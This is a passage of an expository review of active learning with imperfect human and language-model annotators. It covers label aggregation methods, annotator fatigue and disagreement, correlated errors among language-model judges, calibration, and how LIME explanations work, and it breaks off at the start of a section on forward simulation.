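An annotator may know the subject well and still not have decided where the category ends. Someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" may hesitate over a page that sells basketball jerseys. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) based their model of this problem on a 2014 user study by Kulesza and co-workers. People in that study put off deciding about such pages until they had seen several, then chose one label for the whole group. When the category was "travel", they made separate decisions about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

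In the model, the annotator answers some types of question correctly from the start and says "I don't know" to the others. Each new example of an unfamiliar type has a probability b of causing an epiphany, after which the annotator labels every example of that type correctly. An epiphany therefore takes an average of 1/b questions. If the clerk has not decided whether complaints about descaling tablets count as kettle complaints, and b is 0.1, the learner will need an average of 10 questions about the tablets to get a decision, with a 1% chance of needing more than 44.

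The wait matters most when the unfamiliar examples lie close to the boundary the learner is seeking. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a cut-off at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1. When the annotator could not at first answer questions about points between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions rose roughly in proportion to 1/b. When the difficult points lay between 0.7 and 0.9, b hardly affected the number of extra questions, because the learner soon ruled that range out.

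They found the same pattern when the task was to tell handwritten 5s from all other digits. If the annotator could not label 3s at first, which look like 5s, and epiphanies were rare, active learning needed as many labels as random selection. If the difficult digit was 1, active learning kept a large advantage.

The model optimistically assumes that the annotator never guesses and never reverses a decision. A clerk without a "don't know" button might label some descaling complaints "kettle" and others not, and those conflicting labels would stay in the training data even after the clerk had decided how to label such complaints. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the annotator a screenful of similar examples, which might prompt a decision without a separate query for each.

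### Fatigue and drift

Researchers who simulate tired annotators have had little data to work from. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assumes that annotators begin to tire after 50 labels and illustrates the effect with a 2% loss of performance at each further stage. The literature it reviewed contained no figures for specific tasks.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, measured how agreement changed during a real labelling project. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. Their agreement, measured by a version of the kappa statistic (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. This means two annotators chose the same label for roughly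 94% of tweets at the start and 70% at the end. Two of the three also gave the same label to more and more tweets in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention.

Working speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to less than 9, but it fell most early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after the speed had levelled off. Longer tweets did not cause noticeably more disagreement either.

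The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. But long gaps were also more common in the later batches, when the students faced deadlines and exams, so the study cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effects of tiredness and outside pressure. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task in which the line between "negative" and "neutral" was often unclear. The annotators could not see one another's labels, but those who worked at the same time might have talked.

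### Disagreement as error or as information

The usual response to conflicting labels is to take a majority vote, which assumes that each example has one correct label that annotators sometimes miss. Supporters of an alternative view, often called human label variation, argue that several labels can be legitimate and that a vote discards information about who holds which opinion.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that majority voting hides disagreement about which comments are toxic. They used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity, with five people per comment. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" and "not toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. If four people find a comment harmless and the fifth, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it toxic, a majority vote labels the comment "not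 toxic" and leaves the fifth person's rating out of the training data.

Jury learning keeps the individual ratings and trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The person deploying the classifier then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts their members' ratings and reports the median verdict.

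On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the annotators' demographic groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so people in the same group also differed in predictable ways.

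Knowing who the annotator was improves the predictions, so much of the disagreement must reflect lasting differences between people rather than random slips. Some people may simply give higher ratings to everything, so these differences need not be differences of opinion about particular comments. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting for each annotator's general tendency to rate high or low was enough to make predictions much more accurate.

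The choice of jury also affected the results. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the resulting juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Using them changed 14% of the classifications, but that does not show that the new ones were better. Gordon and colleagues treat the choice of jury as a value judgement that the people deploying a classifier should make openly.

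Chew and colleagues propose a test of which view suits a dataset. Two months after labelling the sentence pairs, the four annotators reviewed all the labels and the written reasons for them, without knowing who had written each one. If each pair had one correct label, whether a reviewer accepted a label should depend mainly on the pair. If the annotators held different but stable views, acceptance should depend more on who wrote the label and who reviewed it.

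Differences between reviewers accounted for slightly more of the variation than differences between pairs (variances of 1.16 and 0.94), and some combinations of annotator and reviewer agreed more than others (variance of 0.23). Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits the idea of individual truths better than the idea of a single truth. But a reviewer who rejects many labels may just be strict, and four people are too few to estimate reliably how much reviewers differ.

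The annotators' reviews of their own labels are more persuasive. In the fitted models, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Annotators evidently stood by many labels that would be counted as errors under a majority vote. Reviewers also accepted about 90% of labels overall, which suggests that many of the sentence pairs had more than one defensible answer.

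One way to decide whether labelers' disagreement is error or a real difference of opinion is to ask whether further evidence could settle the question. Evidence could settle which digit someone wrote, whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, and which product a customer is complaining about, so it makes sense to treat disagreement there as error. No such evidence exists for whether a complaint is rude or a comment is offensive, and averaging the labels would hide the fact that people differ. Medical diagnosis has a right answer in principle even when doctors dispute it, but a simple vote may be a poor way to find it if some of the doctors know more about the condition.

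Most subjective tasks will contain both kinds of disagreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat the unclear line between "negative" and "neutral" as a feature of the tweets and the decline in the later batches as a fault in the process. A project can begin to separate the two if it records who gave each label and later asks some annotators the same question again. An annotator who changes their answer probably slipped, was unsure or has since learned something. If the answer stays the same, the annotator may hold a different view or may be repeating a mistake.

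## Methods for learning from fallible annotators, and how they fare on real labels

The simplest check on a doubtful label is to ask another annotator. More elaborate methods estimate which annotators tend to be wrong, or choose which one to ask. Each method works only if the annotators' errors follow a certain pattern. Until recently, researchers mostly tested these methods on simulated annotators, whose errors followed a pattern the researchers chose.

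### Repeated labels and majority vote

Suppose an odd number n of clerks each decide whether a complaint concerns a kettle or a toaster. If each is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of clerks who are wrong, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clerks from n. With five clerks and q = 0.26, the chance is 9.6% that exactly three are wrong, 1.7% that exactly four are, and 0.1% that all five are. The majority is therefore wrong 11.4% of the time, less than half as often as one clerk, but the company has to pay for five labels per complaint.

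Voting helps only if q is below one half, and it can do harm when the clerks differ in skill. If one clerk is right 95% of the time and two others 65%, the majority is right only 85% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the first clerk alone. A weighted vote solves this, provided the company knows how accurate each clerk is. If errors are independent, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.94 for the first clerk and 0.62 for each of the others, so the first clerk outvotes them both.

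### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate annotators' error rates without any correct labels. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that label to an example of that class. The method estimates the matrices and the true classes in turn:

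1. Take the majority vote on each example as a first guess at its class.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the current guesses to estimate their matrix, and count the guesses to estimate how common each class is.
3. For each example, multiply the frequency of each possible class by the matrix entries for the labels the annotators gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These probabilities are the new guesses.
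4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Suppose kettle and toaster complaints are equally common. Clerk A labels 90% of each kind correctly. Clerks B and C label 95% of kettle complaints correctly but also label 40% of toaster complaints "kettle". Now A labels a complaint "toaster", while B and C label it "kettle". Multiplying the probabilities of these three labels gives 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.090 if the complaint is about a kettle, and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is about a toaster. The model gives "toaster" a probability of 61%, despite the majority vote for "kettle", because B and C so often mislabel toaster complaints.

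A confusion matrix can describe an annotator who errs mostly in one direction, but it has many entries to estimate, with 36 per annotator if there are six classes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, a simpler model that uses one number for each annotator's ability and one for each example's difficulty. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, GLAD allows for examples that are hard for everyone, but it assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction.

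Step 3 multiplies the matrix entries, which is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true class. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with two similar annotators and a third who differs from them. Assuming independence there produces the wrong label, even with each annotator's exact error rates.

The same thing can happen with the clerks. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C secretly copies B. A labels a complaint "toaster", and B and C label it "kettle". Counting B and C as separate evidence gives "kettle" a probability of 58%, whereas counting them once gives "toaster" 63%. Estimating the error rates from the labels makes this worse. Because B and C always agree, their estimated error rates tend to be low and A's tends to be high.

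Some projects start from gold labels instead of a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to combine labels from two language models. There is no majority when the two disagree, so the study uses 400 human gold labels to set the Dawid-Skene model's starting values.

### Choosing the annotator along with the example

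Combining labels from several annotators means paying for each label. In Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning, the learner chooses what to ask and whom to ask together. It weighs the usefulness of a label, and the chance that the annotator will answer or answer correctly, against the annotator's price. For example, an expensive engineer may be worth asking about a burnt switch but not about a missing lid.

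CEAL (cost-effective active learning, 2017) also compares every pairing of example and annotator, and it allows for specialists, so a clerk with a poor overall record may still be the best value for complaints about power cables. This works only if an annotator's record on similar examples predicts their accuracy on the next one.

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, propose a method called OLAS for projects that can afford only one label per example, such as sorting warranty claims at Ford. OLAS ranks examples by the classifier's entropy and annotators by accuracy. The most accurate annotator gets the most uncertain examples, up to the number they can handle, the next most accurate gets the next most uncertain, and so on. Ahadi and colleagues prove that this minimizes the highest chance of error on any label, provided that every annotator's chance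 of error rises with the classifier's entropy and falls with the annotator's accuracy. This condition rules out specialists like CEAL's, because it makes the same annotator best on every example.

OLAS also sets a limit on the chance of error. Suppose the chance of error is e(1 − a), where e is the entropy and a the annotator's accuracy, and the limit is 0.2. An annotator with 80% accuracy can then label examples with entropy up to 1, but one with 60% accuracy can label only those with entropy up to 0.5. When the better annotators are fully occupied, OLAS therefore skips the harder examples.

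In simulations on five public datasets, OLAS had the highest average F1 score in nine of ten comparisons. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right; 1 is perfect.) Some leads were large, such as 0.78 against 0.40 for the next best method on heart-disease data. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its calculated chance of error reached 0.2, and OLAS rejected any label whose chance exceeded 0.2. These matching rules let OLAS avoid nearly all wrong labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are linked.

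With real workers, the large lead disappeared. Ahadi and colleagues used 700 music clips that 44 paid workers had sorted into ten genres. The workers supplied only 9.6% of the possible labels, so a program fitted to their behaviour filled in the rest. OLAS scored 0.682. A simpler variant, which matched the most uncertain clips to the most accurate workers but set no limit on error, scored 0.690. Random clips matched to workers in the same way scored 0.677, and random clips with random workers scored 0.650, so the matching accounted for most of the gain. Majority voting came last with 0.577, partly because its labelling budget covered far fewer clips.

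The rule can also perpetuate a bad first estimate. An annotator who starts with a low score gets only easy examples and has no chance to show skill on hard ones. Ahadi and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the budget for examples outside each annotator's usual range.

### Relabelling doubtful examples

Two other methods collect extra labels only where they seem to be needed. Incremental relabelling, from 2011, selects both informative new examples and old ones whose labels may be wrong. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates at each step whether relabelling an old example would be more informative than labelling a new one.

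Bayes' rule gives a way to compare relabelling a complaint with labelling a new one. Suppose the classifier gives a complaint a 95% probability of being about a kettle, but a clerk who is right 80% of the time labelled it "toaster". The odds for "kettle" were 19 to 1, and the clerk's label divides them by 4, which leaves a probability of 83%. The label is probably wrong, but 0.67 bits of uncertainty remain. An unlabelled complaint at 97% has only 0.19 bits, so relabelling the first complaint is the better use of money. Labelling a new complaint at 51%, which has almost 1 bit, would be better still.

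This works only if the classifier has learned enough from other examples to contradict the wrong label and the second annotator does not repeat the first one's mistake.

### Abstentions as evidence

A skipped question, though usually counted as a loss, can help locate a boundary because people tend to hesitate over borderline cases. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) uses this tendency to search for a cut-off when the annotator may give a wrong label or decline to answer.

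In the search for the first unsafe toaster, which is number 300 of 1,000, their algorithm would repeatedly query the clerk about toasters 250, 500 and 750 and compare the labels and the number of abstentions. If the clerk declines clearly more often at 500 than at 750, the cut-off must be closer to 500 than to 750, and the algorithm drops everything above 750. A clear majority of "unsafe" labels at 750 would justify the same step. The algorithm then repeats the process on the remaining three-quarters of the range. It does not require the clerk's error or abstention rates in advance.

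Yan and colleagues consider three conditions:

- Abstentions never become less likely closer to the cut-off, and the labels the annotator does give are right at least half the time.
- Both abstentions and errors stay below limits that fall with distance from the cut-off.
- Abstentions rise steadily towards the cut-off, without levelling off.

If all three hold, the learner can rely on the abstentions alone. Suppose the learner is looking for a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1, and that both the chance of an answer and the amount by which the label's accuracy exceeds 50% grow with the square root of the distance from the cut-off. The learner then needs on the order of 10 questions to find the cut-off to within 0.01, compared with 1,000 if it can use only the labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But if the annotator abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and the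 cut-off lies in that range, the learner can't use the abstentions to tell where in the range it is.

The comparison also treats repeated answers about one toaster as independent. And a clerk who wrongly puts the boundary at toaster 400 will probably hesitate around 400, so the abstentions would support the same wrong boundary as the labels.

*Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) deals with annotators who skip questions for a different reason: they don't know the answer. The learner estimates which questions a particular annotator will answer and uses this estimate when it selects examples.

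### A cheap annotator and an expert

The methods so far have no defence against a mistake that every annotator makes. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, add an expert whose labels define what is correct. Their example is a hospital where a physician's time is expensive and medical residents are cheaper. Residents are usually right about common cases but may consistently misjudge rare ones. The algorithm works in rounds, each aiming for half the previous error:

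1. Find the examples on which the classifiers not yet ruled out still disagree.
2. Get labels from both the resident and the physician for some of these, and train a second classifier to predict where the two will differ.
3. Send the examples with a predicted difference to the physician and the others to the resident, then use the new labels to rule out more classifiers.

If the second classifier predicts a difference where there is none, it wastes some of the physician's time. If it misses a real difference, the resident's wrong label enters the training data, and such labels bias the result because they cluster in certain types of case. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore require the second classifier to miss very few differences, even if it sends the physician too many cases.

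The method needs fewer labels from the physician if the resident is right about a good share of the borderline cases and the second classifier can recognise those cases. Learning where the resident and physician differ also requires labels, but the number grows with v/e, where v is the lowest achievable error and e is the permitted excess over it. The main labelling requirement grows with v²/e². For v = 0.05 and e = 0.001, these ratios are 50 and 2,500.

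The resident's errors don't have to be random, but the method assumes that the expert is always right and that someone has already decided who the expert is.

### A test with hired annotators

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, tested several of these methods on labels from people. They drew 3,000 texts from each of three datasets and hired annotators through the freelance platform Upwork. Each annotator went through all 3,000 texts from a dataset, giving each text a label or entering 0 to abstain. The instructions for the complaints dataset estimated 20 to 25 hours of work, for which each annotator received $120.

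| | AG News | Consumer Complaints | Wikipedia Movie Plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4 news topics | 6 financial products | 4 film genres |
| Annotators | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean accuracy | 74% | 79% | 56% |
| Texts skipped | 3.4% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

Accuracy varied greatly between annotators, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for the news and 24 for the films.

The learner was BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. It started with 500 correctly labelled texts and could buy labels for 2,500 more over ten rounds, spending up to 100 units per round. Totakura and colleagues ranked the annotators by their accuracy on another 500 texts and set prices from 1 to 10, charging most for the most accurate annotator. Each result is an average of three runs, tested on 10,000 texts.

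Four of the eight methods chose only the text and picked an annotator at random. One selected texts at random, one by entropy, and two (Coreset and BADGE) by rules that favour a varied batch. The other four were designed for fallible annotators. Incremental and ActiveLab could request several labels for one text, while CEAL and ImpOr looked for the best single annotator. ImpOr comes from a 2020 paper by Chakraborty, who is also one of Totakura's co-authors.

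No method was best on every dataset. On AG News, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr led at budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 300 units, but at 100 units their lead over choosing both text and annotator at random was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.08 to 0.13). On the complaints, ActiveLab significantly outperformed Incremental and ImpOr. On the film plots, Incremental came first and ImpOr last. With 28 pairs of methods per dataset, one or two differences would look significant by chance even if all methods were equally good.

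Methods designed for fallible annotators tended to do better than the others, and relabelling tended to beat looking for a single best annotator. The relabelling methods were also much faster. On AG News, choosing one batch took about 30 seconds with Incremental and 107 seconds with ActiveLab, compared with more than 20 minutes with CEAL or ImpOr.

The film plots seem to show why fewer, better labels can win. This table gives the average number of texts each method queried per round, with the number labelled correctly in brackets:

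| | AG News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text and annotator | 18.7 (13.3) | 18.8 (13.5) | 20.1 (11.4) |
| CEAL | 16.4 (7.7) | 10.1 (8.2) | 17.0 (14.0) |
| ImpOr | 10.1 (2.9) | 14.2 (4.5) | 27.6 (13.0) |
| ActiveLab | 18.4 (6.6) | 19.0 (8.0) | 23.3 (10.2) |
| Incremental | 4.3 (3.3) | 4.2 (3.1) | 4.1 (3.0) |

On the film plots, Incremental queried about four texts per round and got three correct labels, while ImpOr queried nearly 28 and got 13 correct ones. After ten rounds, Incremental had added about 30 correct and 10 wrong labels to the original 500, leaving 98% of its training set correct. ImpOr had added 130 correct and 146 wrong labels, leaving 81% correct. Totakura and colleagues attribute ImpOr's poor result to these wrong labels.

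That explanation does not fit the rest of the table. On the film plots, CEAL added about 140 correct labels and only 30 wrong ones, yet it did no better than random selection and significantly worse than Incremental. On AG News, ImpOr was among the best methods even though only 28% of its labels were correct. The results must therefore also depend on which texts a method selects, which the number of correct labels does not measure.

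Starting with clean labels also favours cautious methods. Forty new labels can do little damage to a classifier that already has 500 correct ones, and on AG News the accuracy of all the methods hardly changed over ten rounds. When Totakura and colleagues started ActiveLab with only 50 or 100 correct labels, its accuracy rose. A project that starts with no clean labels might need more than four new labels per round.

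They also limited the AG News learner to three annotators. CEAL improved markedly with only the three most accurate, which suggests it had been choosing annotators badly from the full group. ActiveLab did slightly worse with the best three, because their high prices left it with fewer labels. All the methods deteriorated quickly with the worst three.

### Mistakes that every annotator made

The whole group labelled every text, so their labels can show whether the annotators erred independently. If ten annotators each mislabel 26% of texts and their errors are independent, all ten should mislabel the same text with probability 0.26^10, which is about 0.004 texts out of 3,000. On AG News, all ten mislabelled 89 texts, so their errors were not independent.

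| | All wrong: observed | All wrong: expected | All correct: observed | All correct: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89 | 0.004 | 272 | 150 |
| Complaints | 36 | 0.0006 | 671 | 271 |
| Film plots | 16 | 1.7 | 19 | 18 |

The expected figures assume that all annotators in a group are equally accurate. Differences in accuracy would make unanimous errors even rarer, so they cannot explain the excess.

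The annotators could have made the same errors without copying one another, because some texts are hard for everyone and some categories overlap. Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model both need errors to be independent given the true class, and these clearly were not. For those 89 news items, 3% of the total, asking more of the same annotators could not have produced the gold label.

One of the 89 items describes a Bloomberg survey in which currency traders were unusually pessimistic about the dollar. Nine annotators labelled it "Business" and one labelled it "Sports", but the gold label is "World". Totakura and colleagues count all ten labels as wrong, although they call the "Business" labels understandable because that category overlaps with "World".

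"Sports" is plainly wrong, but "Business" describes the story better than "World". If the gold label records the section in which a news service filed the story, the annotators could not have worked it out from the text. They were asked what the story was about, and nine of them gave a sensible answer. Further evidence could settle where the story was filed, but the gold label looks wrong as a description of what the story is about.

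If all 89 gold labels were wrong and the annotators right, mean accuracy on AG News would be 77% instead of 74%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since people can agree on a wrong answer. The classifier's test set comes from the same source, so a learner that picks up the annotators' sensible use of "Business" also scores lower for it.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning should separate plausible differences in labelling from mistakes when choosing examples, choosing annotators and recording labels. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting annotators give a second choice. Several might have put "World" second for the currency story, which would have indicated to the learner that the story was on a boundary between categories.

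Totakura and colleagues also repeated the AG News test with ten conventional machine-learning models as annotators, the usual kind of simulated annotator in this research. The models were trained on the learner's initial 500 texts and were 56% to 83% accurate. With these annotators, most methods stayed level or got worse. ActiveLab peaked at 88.3% and ImpOr at 88.2%, whereas both peaked above 89% with human annotators.

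These models had learned from the same 500 texts as the classifier, so they could give it little new information, whereas the human annotators brought knowledge from outside. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because ImpOr's curve already started at about 87% with the models and 88.6% with people, a wider gap than the one between the two peaks.

### Language models as annotators

Large language models also bring knowledge from outside the training set, and they cost far less than human annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at labelling German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, as distinct from criticism of immigration policy. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the same number for about $4, and the whole pool of nearly 26,000 for $28.

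Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on human labels and on labels from GPT-5.2, then tested them against the majority vote of several people. With 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2, the classifiers did about as well as with 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four did better than with the 3,800 human ones. The best scored an F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.726 with the human labels. The fourth did slightly worse, at 0.718 compared with 0.740. Annotators often disagreed on this task, and each human training label came from one person, so the comparison was with individual opinions.

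Choosing what to label matters less at these prices. None of the four active-learning rules reliably outperformed random selection, whether people or models supplied the labels. However, another language model had already removed the irrelevant comments, and active learning might help more in an unfiltered collection.

Replacing one overall question with two specific ones improved both human agreement and GPT-5.2's labels. In a pilot with the single question, human annotators agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.175). Hakimi and colleagues then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 had marked 29 percentage points more comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile than people did with the single question, but this gap almost disappeared with two.

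However, all four combinations of model and instructions marked comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, but no vote among these models would have corrected the error.

The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Uncertainty sampling would rarely select these errors for labeling, and a moderator who reviewed only the cases the classifier was unsure about would seldom see them.

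*Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the human annotator with a mixture of small language models and adds a step that looks for unreliable labels. It reports results comparable to human annotation and better than those from any single model. Combining models helps less when they often make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

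Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs, the same type of task as in Chew and colleagues' study. The gold label was the majority of 100 human answers. If k annotators' errors have an average correlation r, their votes contain about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For Kohli's models, r was 0.391, so nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 1/r, which is 2.6.

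All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% the vote would have reached if errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%. The underlying difficulty, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, is that if models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their labels alone do not determine how often each model is wrong.

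For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human labels per pair were worth about 5.8 independent votes. That figure is probably too high, because the labels were drawn at random from the pool of 100 for each pair, which removes any lasting similarity between particular annotators. The gold label was also decided by a human majority, so a reading that all the models shared and most people did not would count as a common error, even if it was defensible.

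More accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. In their main test, five small open-weight models, each with two sets of instructions, gave ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for making decisions.

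However, a few accurate annotators who share mistakes can still be right more often than a more varied group that includes weak ones. When Hossain and colleagues combined six large models with five small ones, the 11 votes were worth 3.8 independent ones, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three large models from different companies were worth only 1.4 independent votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Shared mistakes do reduce how much confidence the annotators' agreement deserves. In Kohli's test, the nine models were wrong about 9% of the pairs on which they all agreed.

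Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the models against a small set of trusted labels to find the errors they share. Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm can use such labels during training, with the language model as the cheap annotator and a person as the expert. It can handle errors like those on the border-control comments, because they depend on the topic and a second classifier could learn to recognise them. People would then label the comments on that topic, and the model would label most of the rest.

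## What users can tell about a classifier from its outputs and explanations

To correct a classifier usefully, a person needs some idea of what it has learned. The screen usually shows the predicted label, often with a confidence score and sometimes with a local explanation of that one prediction. People can misread all three, even when they know the subject well.

### Labels and confidence scores

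Users cannot tell from a correct label what rule the classifier used. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. Every wolf in its 20 training photos had snow in the background and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Even after seeing both errors, ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and only 12 named snow as a feature it might be using.

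A classifier can have the same fault despite a high test score. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of the held-out posts right, partly by relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites on the same subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of these cues was right 69% of the time on the websites, but a user comparing test scores would have rejected it because it got only 89% of the held-out posts right.

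Users can read a confidence score as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 97% of predictions with a score of 0.97 are right, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the complaint sorter gives 4,400 of the 5,000 complaints a score of 0.97. If it is calibrated, about 132 of those predictions are wrong. But the clerk would see the same 0.97 if 800 were wrong and the accuracy on those complaints were only 82%.

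A single prediction can't show whether the classifier is well calibrated. To check, the company has to collect correct labels for a random sample, group the predictions by score and compare each group's score with the share of its predictions that were right. If the clerk who supplies these labels applies the wrong standard, a classifier that has learned the same standard will appear well calibrated.

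Calibration is also only an average, so predictions with a score of 0.90 may be right 90% of the time overall, but 100% of the time for short complaints and 80% for long ones. A classifier that gives every complaint a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half the complaints are about kettles, but it is useless for sorting them.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to show which parts of an input a prediction depends on. It is a feature-attribution method, meaning that it scores each feature, such as a word, by how much it counted for or against the prediction. LIME can explain any classifier because it only needs to query it:

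1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Pick a small number of influential words, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of these words are present.
5. Show the user those words and their coefficients in the linear model.

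In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

f is the classifier, z is an altered copy of the original, and z′ is a list with a one for each word the copy keeps and a zero for each word it loses. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity, and for text it rules out any model that uses more than a set number of words.

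Suppose we delete only "water" and "boil" from the complaint "Water won't boil". D is the share of these two words that is missing, and σ is 1.

| Text | Classifier's probability of "kettle" | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water won't boil | 0.95 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Water won't | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| won't boil | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| won't | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The best linear fit is 0.54 + 0.25 × water + 0.25 × boil, so the clerk sees a score of +0.25 for each word. The clerk might reasonably expect removing "boil" to lower the probability by 0.25, but it lowers it by only 0.05. Either word alone raises the probability almost as much as both together, which a sum of separate scores can't represent. The linear fit also gives the original complaint a probability of 1.04, which is impossible.

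Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly, and suggest showing users how well it fits. LIME can also explain a prediction only by the parts it removes. If a classifier calls every sepia-toned photo "retro", deleting patches of the photo will not reveal why. The scores apply only to texts close to the original, so "water" might count against the label "kettle" in a complaint about a toaster that fell into a sink. The scores for the same text can also vary between runs because the copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

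LIME did help the students with the huskies. After they saw which patches of each photo had influenced the classifier, 25 of the 27 named snow and only three still trusted the classifier. However, no comparison group looked at the photos again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer. Snow is also easy to recognise as a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf.

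### Predicting the classifier's decisions

A common test of whether people understand a classifier is forward simulation, in which they predict its output for new inputs. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out how accurate an explanation has to be. They simulated both the classifier and its explanations, so they knew the true reason for every decision.

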